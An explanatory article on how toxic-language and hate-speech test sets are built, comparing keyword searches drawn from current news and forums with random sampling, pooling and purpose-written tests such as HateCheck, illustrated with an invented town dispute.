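# Building toxic-language test sets from trending news and online communities

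## How a test set is built from current news and forum posts

Toxic language is text that insults, demeans or threatens people, or incites hatred against them. Social media companies look for it with detectors, which are models that classify text as toxic or not. Developers of large language models try to keep it out of their models' output. Both groups measure their progress with test sets, which are fixed collections of labeled texts kept apart from the training data.

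One way to build a toxic-language test set is to list the topics that people are currently arguing about, in the press or on forums, and turn them into search terms. Software then adds more terms, collects matching posts, and labels them. This method is inexpensive and provides recent material, but researchers disagree about whether the result is a fair test.

### Toxic language and hate speech

Hate speech is a kind of toxic language. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition of it as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. This definition does not cover remarks about states, public officials or the tenets of a faith. International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

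Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, similarly separate abuse directed at a person, such as insults and harassment, from abuse directed at a group, which is what researchers usually mean by hate speech. Calling a stranger an idiot is therefore toxic but not hate speech.

How a study defines hate speech can greatly change how much of it the study finds. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators sort random tweets from 21 September 2022 into hateful, offensive and neutral, and 1.0% of the German ones were labeled hateful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled German tweets from the same day but applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, and got 0.25%. Political groups were the target of 66% of the German hate in the earlier study,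 so a rule that leaves out political targets would account for most of the gap. In the 2024 data, tweets that were offensive but not hateful were from 2.5 times (French) to 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, so a test set for toxic language in general has many more positive examples to draw on than one for hate speech.

### Checking a detector and checking a writer

A test set can be used to test how well a model detects toxic language or to test what a model generates. In a detection test, the model classifies each text, and the tester compares the result with the label. In a generation test, a language model is given each text as a prompt to continue or reply to, and the tester scores the output. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) sorts existing datasets into similar groups and adds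 a third for rewriting toxic text in neutral words.

The best-known generation test is RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 prompts from English web text. The tester has a model write several continuations of each prompt and scores their toxicity with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. One common measure is the highest score among a prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts. Another is the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

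Collected posts can be used to test either toxicity detectors or text generators, but errors enter the two tests in different places. In a detector test, the error comes from mislabeled posts, because the detector's answers are compared with those labels. A generation test doesn't need labels on its prompts, since harmless prompts sometimes lead to toxic continuations too, but its score depends on how the output is rated. If a detector rates the output, its mistakes directly affect the score.

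### Why anyone searches by keyword

Toxic posts are rare. In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) put abusive tweets at 0.1% to 3% of all tweets, depending on the label. Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages, from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French.

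At such rates, labelling random posts wastes nearly all of the effort. In the 2026 study, three annotators read each of 30,000 random English tweets and found 58 hateful ones. At that rate, building a test set with 1,000 hateful English tweets would mean labelling more than half a million. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), Rahman, Murthy and colleagues paid crowd workers about $5,000 to label 9,667 tweets, with three workers per tweet. Labelling half a million tweets at the same price would cost over $250,000.

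Searching for likely abusive posts first makes the work practical. Vidgen and Derczynski found that abusive posts made up 36.7% of the average training dataset in their review, while the share on real platforms is probably below 1%. Researchers often split one collection into a training part and a test part, so the test part has the same inflated share.

### The stages, with an invented example

Suppose the council of Eastmere, an invented town, plans to turn the closed Fairview Hotel into lodgings for migrant farm workers, and residents are arguing about it.

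The builders begin by listing topics from a month of stories in the local paper and the busiest threads on the town forum. They then rank the topics, perhaps by number of comments or by how many comments the moderators deleted. The hotel ranks first, ahead of a rise in bus fares. *ToxiREX* (2026), a recent dataset, relies heavily on this step. Its builders chose Reddit posts connected to major events and collected comment threads from them in six languages.

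Keyword extraction turns the articles and threads about the hotel into a short list of search terms. A common method is to pick words that are much more frequent there than in ordinary text. For Eastmere this might give "Fairview", "farm workers", "#SaveFairview" and the name of Councillor Dunmore, who proposed the plan. None of these is an insult. They are trend-based keywords, meaning search terms taken from what is currently prominent or disputed. Finding one in a post is evidence that the post belongs to a heated argument, but not that it is abusive, unlike finding one of the "hate words" that many earlier projects searched for.

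The next stage, keyword expansion, lengthens the short list. Software can add words that occur in similar contexts or that are frequent in a first batch of matching posts, and a language model can suggest nicknames and variant spellings. For Eastmere, "pickers" and "Dunmore out" would be useful additions, but an irrelevant word like "breakfast" might also be added because it often appears near "hotel". *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (2025) describes a real case, which began with toxic words instead of news topics. Three native speakers read a labelled training set and noted the words that were frequent in each toxic category. The team then expanded the list, removed duplicates and irrelevant words, and ended with 604 keywords.

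Retrieval is the simplest stage. The builders search an archive of posts and retrieve every post that contains at least one word or phrase from the keyword list. The Persian team searched a Twitter archive covering 2011 to 2022. The search misses a post that misspells "Fairview" and uses no other keyword, or one that says only "those people at the old hotel". When too many posts match, the builders usually keep a random sample.

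The matching posts still need labels, which a keyword rule, a classifier or a language model can assign automatically. In the Eastmere example, the labeller has to mark "Dunmore should resign" as criticism, a threat against Dunmore as toxic, and a post calling the farm workers vermin as both toxic and hate speech. The Persian project labelled tweets by the toxic keywords they contained and counted tweets with none as neutral. It used these tweets as training data and tested its models on an existing test set. The same rule would be a poor way to label a test set, because a program that only looked up the 604 words would get a perfect score.

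Other projects use human annotators at this point. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators labelled a subset by hand, and the researchers compared several models as toxicity detectors, then used the best method to label the remaining texts. *ToxiREX* used a commercial language model to label 125,000 training comments, but native speakers labelled just under 3,000 test comments.

In the final selection, the builders remove copies from the labelled posts, may limit how many posts one author contributes, and decide how large the toxic share of the test set should be. The limit on authors helps prevent cases like one widely used dataset in which nearly all of the racist tweets came from a single account. The Persian team combined 3,291 toxic tweets with 3,200 neutral ones. Founta and colleagues stayed closer to real conditions by drawing 87.5% of their 80,000 tweets at random and the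 rest from tweets with strongly negative wording and at least one offensive term. The Eastmere builders might settle on 300 toxic posts and 300 others.

### Prevalence, precision and recall

Three measures describe the results of a search. Suppose people in Eastmere wrote 100,000 posts during the month, and a reader has labelled all of them correctly.

| | Toxic | Not toxic | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
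| Matched a keyword | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Matched no keyword | 600 | 95,400 | 96,000 |
| All posts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of texts in a collection that are toxic, which is 1% for the whole month and 10% among the matched posts. Precision is the share of selected texts that are toxic, so it is also 10% (400 of 4,000). Recall is the share of all toxic texts that the search selected, which is 40% (400 of 1,000). With the keyword search, labellers find ten times as many toxic posts for each post they label, but the search misses 600 of the 1,000 toxic posts.

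The builders can measure precision by labelling the posts they collected. Recall is harder to measure because it also depends on the posts they didn't collect. A random sample of 1,000 unmatched posts would contain only about six toxic ones, too few for a good estimate of how many the search missed or what those posts were like. Rahman and colleagues describe choosing which posts to label as a trade-off between high prevalence, which keeps labelling costs down, and coverage of the forms that hate takes. Their examples of tweets that a list of hate words would miss include some that demean Republicans or liberals in everyday vocabulary.

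Precision and recall also describe detectors, with "selected" now meaning "flagged as toxic". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages F1 over the classes. A detector's precision depends heavily on prevalence. For example, if a detector flags 90% of toxic posts and mistakenly flags 5% of the others, then on the balanced set of 600 posts it flags 270 toxic posts and 15 others, for a precision of about 95%. Over the whole month, the same detector flags 900 toxic posts and 4,950 others, and its precision falls to about 15%. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that if 70% of a dataset is hate speech, a system that calls everything hate speech has 70% precision and 100% recall.

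### How common the practice is, and who objects

Keyword search is the most common way to collect this kind of data. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages, 73 of which used keywords. Twenty-six drew on particular pages or forums where the builders expected abuse, and 25 on the posts of particular users. Seven used heuristics such as a cut-off on a model's score, seven took all the available data, five filtered by location, and twelve used other methods, such as random sampling. Four have no stated method. These numbers add up to more than 135 because 47 datasets combined methods. The counts cover both training and test data, and the keywords include slurs as well as news topics and hashtags, so the number of datasets built on trend-based keywords must be below 73.

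Some argue that a detector should be tested on posts from current disputes, since those are the posts it will have to judge. Others want posts sampled from a whole platform, even if few are toxic, because otherwise the score doesn't show how well the detector would work there. Still others prefer to write short texts that each test one known difficulty, so that the cause of a wrong answer is clear.

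Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can check. They can check whether keywords from current disputes find more toxic text than other searches do, and what those keywords miss; a Dutch study that used keywords from Reddit to search Twitter is directly relevant. They can also check whether keyword expansion brings in new kinds of abuse or mostly adds off-topic posts, how often automatic labels are wrong, and whether the errors favour some detectors over others. Finally, they can measure how fast topics and word meanings change, which determines how soon a set built around the Fairview Hotel stops representing current posts. Whether to replace the set then depends partly on the purpose of the test, since a refreshed set keeps up with the language, while a fixed one allows a fair comparison between this year's detector and last year's.

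## The case for testing on what people are arguing about now

One reason to test on current disputes is that a detector can do well on American tweets from 2017 and still fail on Eastmere's posts about the Fairview Hotel. Supporters also argue that disputes attract abuse, that translated tests contain few local harms and older tests few recent ones, and that taking topics from the public leaves less to the builders' judgment.

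### Disputes attract abuse

If people insult each other more when they argue about the news, a larger share of the posts labeled will be toxic when the search starts from news topics. The harmless posts will be useful too, because angry criticism is harder to tell from abuse than a post about the weather is.

In *The Constant in HATE*, Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024) studied how toxicity varies with topic on Reddit. They gathered 1.5 million comments from 481 communities in English, German, Spanish, Turkish, Arabic and Dutch, using up to 100 popular posts from each community. They assigned each community one of 80 topics, such as politics, travel or gaming, based on a Reddit ranking page. They counted a comment as toxic if it contained any word from several combined word lists, and measured a topic's toxicity as the share of its comments that were toxic.

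Politics and world news were the most toxic topics overall. This partly agrees with a study of news topics by Salminen and colleagues (2020), which found more toxicity in comments about racism, war and Israel-Palestine. On Reddit, travel and history also scored high, which would have been hard to guess from the headlines. The ranking also varied by language. Politics led in English, Dutch and Arabic, but the five most toxic German topics were cryptocurrency, travel, sports, cars and gaming, all of which a test set based only on German political news would have missed.

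The word lists make these rankings uncertain. Native speakers labelled about 1,500 of the comments in the five languages other than Turkish, and the lists caught 53% of the toxic ones, while Perspective API and GPT-4 each caught only 8%. But only 17% of the comments the lists flagged were toxic, and they also flagged 38% of the harmless comments. Tufa and colleagues accepted these false alarms because they wanted to miss as few toxic threads as possible. False alarms matter a great deal in a comparison of topics, however, because the lists included words that are merely negative. A calm discussion of a war could count as toxic, which could have raised the scores of both world news and history.

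Topics also differ from disputes. A politics community discusses politics all year, while trend-based keywords target this month's argument. Tufa and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Hiaeshutter-Rice and Hawkins (2022) that major political events in the United States made Reddit discussions more hostile. The basic claim is therefore plausible, but a builder can't use the Reddit topic study to estimate how many more toxic posts to expect.

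### Local harms and translated tests

Many safety tests for languages other than English are translations of English ones. Translation is cheap and lets researchers compare languages on the same items, but it carries over the concerns of the country where the test was written.

*KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely language models respond to questions that come with images. One half of it is a Korean adaptation of an English benchmark. The team used a model to sort the English questions by whether they referred to anything specific to a culture, and only 8–10% did. Most of the rest were generic questions that could be asked in any country, such as how to make a bomb.

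For the other half, the team collected Korean topics, including the use of gendered insults such as "kimchi woman" and support for Japanese claims to Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls. Someone translating an English test would be unlikely to think of either.

Models scored differently on the two halves, but Kim and colleagues warn against concluding that cultural grounding caused the gap. The halves also differ in the sources of their topics and images and in their question templates. The 8–10% figure is a good reason to add Korean content to the adapted benchmark, which has little of it, but it doesn't show that Korean content is harder for models.

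Results from Southeast Asia give another reason for caution. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) also object to translated tests, but they gathered local material without using news or forums. Native speakers from seven countries listed 1,338 culturally relevant topics, then wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them. The researchers also had professionals translate existing English items, and they tested 20 models on telling harmful text from safe text.

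Being local evidently wasn't enough to make a prompt difficult, since the models mostly did well on the prompts that native speakers had written. GPT-4o, for example, scored 98.1 out of 100 on these prompts in the Southeast Asian languages, compared with 92.3 on the translated ones. (The score combines precision and recall over all possible cut-offs.) It scored only 59.7 on another group, which asked for content about things people should not do in a given country.

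The low score may partly reflect the labels. Annotators disagreed more about culturally specific items than about generic ones. For example, they disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. When scoring prompts, Tasawong and colleagues counted those without a clear majority as safe. This leaves fewer harmful prompts to find, which by itself tends to lower this kind of score. A test built from Eastmere's hotel dispute would have the same problem, since residents who disagree about the hotel may also disagree about which posts are toxic.

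Local tests are now fairly common. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists SGToxicGuard for toxic conversation in Singapore's languages, SEAHateCheck for hate speech in Southeast Asian languages, and Qorgau for safety in Kazakh and Russian, among others. Some tests, such as RabakBench, a 2025 test for Singapore, take their prompts from forums. Tasawong and colleagues object that such prompts mostly reflect people talking to each other and not to a language model. That is a fair objection to using them to test a chatbot, but prompts that reflect people talking to each other are better for testing a detector that moderates a forum.

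### From headlines to test questions in Korea

Three Korean projects show in detail how builders turn public disputes into test items. All three produce questions for language models to answer, so they illustrate how to choose topics and keywords but not how to retrieve toxic posts.

For *SQuARe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2023) wanted questions about the news that a well-meaning person might ask and a model could easily answer badly, such as whether school meals should be free. Such questions aren't toxic, but a careless answer to a sensitive one can reinforce a stereotype or encourage unethical behaviour. Earlier safety work had concentrated on users trying to provoke the model.

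The team collected 18,566 titles. More than half were popular news stories from the portal Naver, published between January 2021 and June 2022. Most of the others came from BigKinds, a service that lists each day's ten main news issues, and about 240 came from petitions that the president's office had answered. Naver's language model HyperCLOVA then listed keywords for each title and wrote three to six questions from the title and keywords. From a headline about a biodegradable mask filter, for instance, it might produce the keywords "eco", "biodegradable" and "bioplastics". The team added this step, a small form of keyword expansion, to reach subjects beyond the headline.

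A classifier removed questions that asked for facts instead of opinions, and 258 crowd workers checked the remaining 60,951. Each question went to three workers, who judged whether it was understandable, subjective, and sensitive. The finished dataset has 51,197 questions, 96% of them sensitive. HyperCLOVA also wrote acceptable and unacceptable answers, which the workers labelled in the same way.

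The SQuARe team also checked whether unfamiliar topics were harder for a classifier that sorted acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. They took distinctive words from headlines of July to September 2021 and dropped the ones about continuing stories, such as rising household debt, which left words about one-off events like Kakao Bank's stock market listing. They kept questions from these stories out of the training data. The classifier was right 77.7% of the time on the unfamiliar topics and 74.6% of the time on the ordinary test set.

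Only 480 answers were about unfamiliar topics, so the difference could be chance, but new topics did not appear to be harder. This counts against the idea that a test has to include the latest disputes to be demanding. The evidence is limited because the task was to judge answers, not to detect toxic posts, and the unfamiliar stories came from the same period as much of the training data.

Topical questions can also be inconvenient to reuse. When Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reused SQuARe for *FINEST*, a project on improving answers to sensitive questions, they kept only questions that make sense at any time and require no special knowledge of current affairs. This and their other filters reduced the training questions from about 37,000 to 9,326.

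*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model's opinions match those of South Koreans. It tests social values rather than toxicity, but its builders chose their topics more systematically than most. They began with monthly lists of the 200 most frequent keywords in each of social, political and economic news from 54 organisations. The lists from August 2022 to July 2023 gave 1,519 different keywords, such as "national pension" and "general strike". The builders added 125 keywords about social conflict, such as "foreigner" and "disabled", from a research firm's monthly reports and an earlier dataset on social bias.

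For each keyword, the team downloaded about eight articles from Naver. They gave GPT-3.5 the keyword and one article at a time, with instructions to write short, non-leading yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four workers edited the questions, and seven of the most diligent checked them again. One question is whether the authorities should publish the movements of mpox patients, as they had done for people with Covid-19. The test has about 4,000 questions, and the answers come from a survey of 6,174 people, with an average of 219 responses per question.

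For the Korean half of KSAFE-MM, Kim and colleagues started from 98 social issues in a 2025 report on what Koreans see as their country's problems. They also collected posts about social issues from DCInside, a large Korean forum, with their titles, dates, view counts and comments. Gemini 3 Pro used this material and a few example topics to produce 50 topics for each of 11 categories of harm. The model then checked the 550 topics for duplicates, and people corrected the categories and discarded 17 topics, leaving 533. Some categories, such as hate and violence, overlap with toxic language, but others, such as copyright, do not.

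### Who chooses the topics

Researchers who write their own list of sensitive topics will mostly list the ones they already know about. KorNAT contrasts its method with an earlier American opinion test, for which experts chose the topics and questions, and argues that keywords from the news are broader and more timely. It also used GPT-3.5 to write the first drafts of its questions, to reduce human bias. The Dutch study that searched Twitter with words from Reddit makes a similar argument for taking keywords from what people post.

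When Kim and colleagues asked a language model directly for topics in every category, the topics clustered on politics, so they brought in the 98 issues and the forum posts. This is an observation from their own work, not a controlled comparison, so a better prompt or a different model might have done as well.

Taking topics from the public doesn't remove bias, however. Editors decide what is in the news, forum users are not a cross-section of the country, and the builders still choose the sources. KorNAT used social, political and economic news, so a third of its monthly keywords came from political reporting. But the method leaves a record. Another researcher can look up the keyword lists and repeat the count with different news sections, which isn't possible with a list that an expert wrote from memory.

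Some abuse also never becomes news. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may under-represent harms that people rarely discuss or that are only beginning to appear. In Eastmere, the test set would include the farm workers because of the hotel, but it would probably miss a family that neighbours have insulted online for years, since no newspaper has written about them and their thread has few comments.

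### How much people still did

Language models wrote most of the material in these projects, but people did much of the checking. In SQuARe, crowd workers received 60,951 questions, and almost 10,000 of those, about one in six, are missing from the finished dataset. A filter trained on the workers' earlier labels had already removed many unsuitable questions before this step.

The workers' disagreements were also useful. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was only 0.45 on whether a question was sensitive and 0.30 on whether an answer was acceptable. The dataset includes the individual votes, so later users can identify disputed items and set them aside or study them separately, which they couldn't do with a single label from one model.

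KorNAT's examples show why its questions needed editing. Although GPT-3.5 was instructed to write yes-or-no questions, its item for the keyword "teacher authority" combined a question about whether a survey could protect teachers' rights with one about what measures should follow from the results.

The survey mattered even more than the editing. On average, GPT-3.5's answers matched those of 29% of respondents, while the most popular answers would have matched 45%. If the builders had let GPT-3.5 supply the correct answers as well as the questions, the test would have measured agreement with GPT-3.5 instead of with South Koreans. A toxic-language test has the same problem if a model alone decides what counts as an insult in Eastmere.

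Topic selection seems easier to automate. The reviewers of KSAFE-MM discarded only 3% of the topics, though they also had to correct some of the categories. But people who review a finished list mainly look for topics that don't belong. If the model overlooked a kind of abuse in the forum posts, a review of the 550 topics would probably not reveal it.

Five of the authors also checked the finished questions and images. Three Korean researchers from outside the project then rated a sample of 110 items. They considered all of them culturally appropriate and 92% harmful, but agreed with each other on harmfulness only 74% of the time. This left some doubt about whether every item belonged in a safety test.

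Kim and colleagues came closer to a fully automatic version in a Japanese pilot with 1,100 questions, which Gemini checked. They present it as preliminary evidence that the method works beyond Korean. It does show that the steps can run in another language and produce questions that some models answer harmfully, but Gemini's approval doesn't establish whether Japanese readers would recognise the issues or agree that the questions are harmful. A Gemini model also wrote the topics for the Korean version. If one family of models both proposes and checks the material, the checker may well miss the same problems the writer missed.

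*CHILLGuard* (2026), a project on Chinese safety data, shows how large such a test can get, with 51,745 items in its test set. Its builders searched Weibo, X and Quora with Chinese keywords and their English translations. They also added real requests sent to commercial language models in China. They say these requests include new ways of evading filters that public datasets lack. They used several models to calibrate the labels.

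Having three people read each of those items would take about 155,000 judgments. This would be expensive but feasible, since SQuARe's crowd workers made more than 180,000 judgments on its questions alone. A builder with less money could have local readers check a random sample to estimate how often the models were wrong, and ask them which disputes were missing from the list.

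## The case for broad sampling and for purpose-written tests

Some critics of a test set built from the Fairview Hotel dispute would want the Eastmere builders to sample posts from the whole forum, including the ones about bus fares and lost cats, because a detector has to judge all of them. Others would want the builders to write the posts themselves, so that each post tests a single ability, such as telling an insult from a quoted insult.

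### Sampling a whole platform

The argument for broad sampling is that a test score should predict how a detector will perform in use. A platform's operators want to know how many toxic posts a detector will catch and how many harmless ones it will flag by mistake. If the test posts are a random sample of the platform's posts, the score estimates both, and the tester can calculate the margin of error. Posts found by keyword search don't support these estimates, because they may differ from the rest in ways nobody has measured.

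Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay to be representative in this sense. They started from an archive of all the tweets posted in 24 hours, about 375 million. They removed retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators read every tweet, after practising on older data until they mostly agreed.

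The team then ran publicly available detectors on HateDay and on a collection of older academic datasets. They measured average precision, which summarises a detector's precision over all levels of recall. The detectors averaged 40% on the academic data and 9.4% on HateDay.

Part of this drop occurs because hate speech makes up only 0.7% of HateDay, and a detector that ranked posts at random would have an average precision about equal to the prevalence of hate speech. The two averages therefore don't show how much worse the detectors were at telling hate from other text, though they give a fair picture of what moderators would face. Even the best detector didn't reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time in any of the 12 samples.

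The case for broad sampling is stronger when detectors are compared on the same posts, which avoids the problem with prevalence. In Spanish, the best open-source detector beat Perspective API on the academic data, 54.9% to 50.9%, but Perspective API did better on HateDay, 34.1% to 11.6%. The order also reversed in Indonesian. A platform that trusted the academic results would have chosen the worse detector in both languages. The open-source detectors may have done better on the academic data because they had trained on some of it.

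A representative sample also lets researchers answer practical questions that they couldn't answer with a keyword sample. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would find only 20–40% of the hate speech in most of the samples. To find more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets.

The sample also revealed gaps in older datasets. Hate against political groups was much more prominent in HateDay than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries. In 10 of the 12 samples, it was also overrepresented among the posts that detectors missed. A search based on political news would probably have found more of it, so this result partly supports trend-based keywords too.

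The main drawback is the amount of annotation required. Because toxic posts are rare, the annotators made about 720,000 judgments to find roughly 1,700 hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample contained only 31, so missing three more of them would lower a detector's recall by almost ten points. HateDay also covers one platform on one day, and a random sample from a single day is full of that day's news. The detectors date from August 2024, and the two general language models among them were small even then, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems.

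### Adding likely toxic posts

Boosted random sampling is one of several methods that try to find more toxic posts while keeping some of the breadth of a random sample. Test-set builders draw most posts at random and add a smaller group that is likely to be toxic. Founta and colleagues did this with tweets from 11 days in 2017. About 4% of their roughly 70,000 random tweets were abusive or hateful, compared with almost half of the roughly 10,000 added for offensive words and negative tone.

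Only the random part of the dataset is unbiased, although Founta and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the whole dataset unbiased. By these percentages, the random part contributed about 2,800 abusive or hateful tweets and the added part nearly 5,000, so most of the toxic tweets in the mixture contain a word from the builders' lists. This is manageable if the builders record which part each tweet came from. A tester can then use the random part to estimate how detectors perform on the platform, and the added part to see how they handle a larger number of toxic tweets.

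Another method uses a weak classifier to choose the posts. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (Mandl, Modha and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition in which teams built detectors for English, German and Hindi. To avoid the bias of handmade lists of hate words, the organisers trained a simple classifier on earlier datasets, aiming for an F1 of only about 0.5, and ran it on tweets from May 2019. They kept every tweet it flagged and a random 5% of the others. Annotators who didn't know the classifier's decisions then labelled the tweets.

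A weak classifier makes many mistakes, so the flagged tweets include harmless ones that resemble abuse, and the random 5% includes some abuse that the classifier missed. But the classifier still shapes the sample. It flagged about 24% of the Hindi tweets and about 1% of the German ones, a gap that may reflect its training data more than how people write in the two languages. It also found a lot of swearing, which isn't toxic language when it insults or threatens nobody. In the English test set of 813 tweets, 418 counted as hateful, offensive or profane, but 287 of those were only profane and just 33 were hate speech.

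The best macro F1 scores for separating these tweets from acceptable ones were between 0.51 and 0.54, lower than in the previous year's competition. Mandl and colleagues think the new sampling method is the likely cause. But random guessing in the right proportions would score about 0.5, and swear words should be easy for a detector to learn. Since 40 teams barely beat guessing, the labels or the scoring may be at fault. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that this kind of sampling makes a test harder.

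### Pooling

Pooling comes from research on search engines, where nobody can read every document to find the relevant ones. Several search systems each select documents, and people judge only those in the combined pool. Rahman and colleagues adapted the method to hate speech.

The researchers began with 13.6 million English tweets, taken at random from May and June 2017 and then cleaned. They trained 25 models, five types on each of five older hate speech datasets, and had every model score every tweet. A tweet entered the pool if at least one model scored it above a set threshold. The researchers then drew as many tweets at random from the pool as their labelling budget allowed. The random draw matters because labelling only the highest-scoring tweets had produced less varied hate speech. Lowering the threshold also adds variety, but lets in more harmless tweets.

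In the final round of about 5,000 tweets, 14.1% were hateful, compared with 5.0% in the dataset of Founta and colleagues. About 13% of the hateful tweets in the pooled set contained no word from a list of known hate words (14.6 for every 100 that did), compared with about 9% in the older dataset (10.4 for every 100). A keyword search using that list would have missed all of these tweets.

Pooling yielded a larger share of hateful tweets and somewhat more varied ones, but differences in labelling may explain part of this result. Rahman and colleagues' annotators could choose only between hateful and not hateful, while Founta and colleagues had a separate label for tweets that were abusive but not hateful. Some of Rahman and colleagues' annotators also marked pornographic tweets as hateful despite instructions not to.

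Hate speech without hate words also remained scarce. The team tested three detectors on 946 held-out tweets, and only 15 of the hateful ones had no listed word. A version of the language model BERT caught the most of these, 4 of the 15, but it caught 65 of the 119 hateful tweets that had a listed word. This suggests that older detectors relied heavily on such words, but with only 15 examples, a single tweet changes the recall by almost seven percentage points.

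Pooling can also miss toxic posts. A high threshold makes the pool shallow, so most posts remain unjudged. Some of those will be toxic, and their absence from the test set is called pool-depth bias. Using too few models, or models that are too similar, causes a related problem called system bias. Both biases can inflate the score of a detector that resembles the nominating models, because the toxic posts it would miss are the least likely to be in the test set.

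The models also reflect the topics of their training data. One of the five older datasets was about the 2020 US election, and another had many sexist posts about sport. If the Eastmere builders used the same 25 models, they would probably miss posts whose only insult to the farm workers is the local nickname "pickers", because none of the models would have learned that word as an insult.

Active learning avoids the need for older datasets. Builders label a few posts, train a model on them, use it to select the next posts to label, and retrain it as they go. When Rahman and colleagues tried this on their labelled tweets, they found about 80% of the hateful ones after labelling half of the set. But they searched only tweets that pooling had already selected, so the experiment can't show whether active learning would find hateful tweets that pooling missed.

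### Testing one ability at a time

The argument for purpose-written tests is that real posts rarely show why a detector failed. Suppose a detector flags the harmless post "Stop calling the farm workers vermin". The cause may be the word "vermin", the mention of farm workers or the angry tone. A tester who writes the posts can change one of these at a time and see whether the detector still flags the post.

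In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) did this systematically for English. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people whose organisations deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short cases. Eighteen of the tests cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless cases that closely resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". The team produced many of the cases by filling in templates with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people. Five annotators checked every case, and the team removed any that caused much disagreement.

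In December 2020, Perspective API classified 76.6% of the cases correctly. It caught every direct threat, but was right on only 3.8% of the sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 15.6% of the cases that quote hate speech to condemn it. A platform using it might therefore have removed posts by people defending the targets of abuse.

The templates revealed a different weakness in a BERT detector trained on older Twitter data. The detector classified about 70% of the cases correctly for six of the groups but only 35% for women, although the sentences differed only in the group they named. These results are too old to describe current detectors, but they show how precisely templates can identify a weakness. A random sample would have to be very large to contain as many examples of each problem.

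*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 27 tests for most of them. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use about themselves, and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Native speakers wrote the 36,582 test cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

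A good result on a purpose-written test is less informative than a bad one. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness, and they recommend HateCheck as a supplement to real posts. The detectors that averaged 9.4% on HateDay averaged 87.2% on the HateCheck cases. The gap again exaggerates the difference in performance, since 69% of the English cases are hateful and random ranking would score about 69%. Even so, the 87.2% is not a reliable forecast of performance on a real platform.

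HateCheck's labels are also unusually clear because it leaves out ambiguous cases. It doesn't test humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. Each case also has to make sense without an earlier post. An argument like the one about the Fairview Hotel would be full of jokes and of replies that depend on earlier posts.

### Writing posts to fool a detector

One way to make written tests harder is to have people try to fool a working detector as they write. In *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators did this on Dynabench, an online platform that immediately shows writers whether they have fooled the model. After each round, the researchers retrained the model on the new entries and the annotators tried again. Four rounds produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the entries were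 small edits of others, intended to turn a hateful post into a harmless one or the reverse.

The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last. This probably understates the model's improvement, because the annotators were getting better too. The entries that fooled it also showed which kinds of hate were hardest to detect. Where the annotators recorded the type of hate, praise for hateful people or events fooled the model 55% of the time, while threats did so only 18% of the time.

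Vidgen and colleagues used most of the entries for training and kept a tenth of each round for testing. The final model had a macro F1 of 92 out of 100 on the test entries from the first round and 76 on those from the last. The later tests were harder, but their labels were also less certain. Agreement among the people who checked original entries fell from 0.82 out of 1 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth. Some apparent errors on the hardest entries may therefore be reasonable disagreements. The entries are also hard for one particular model and might be easy for another detector.

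Annotators who are trying to win don't always write the way people do on a forum. In the second round, some reused one sentence and swapped in different groups, and others wrote posts that no one would plausibly send. The researchers banned such templates, and in the last two rounds they had the annotators take ideas from real hateful posts and change them substantially.

Machines can write such material in much larger amounts. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. They showed it examples of either toxic or harmless statements about a group and had it write more of the same kind. For some statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards wording that the classifier would misjudge.

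About half of ToxiGen's statements for each group came from toxic examples, and 98.2% of all its statements contain no slurs or swear words. This makes it useful for checking whether a detector merely reacts to crude words or mentions of a minority. For instance, a detector that flagged every mention of Muslims would wrongly flag all the harmless statements about them.

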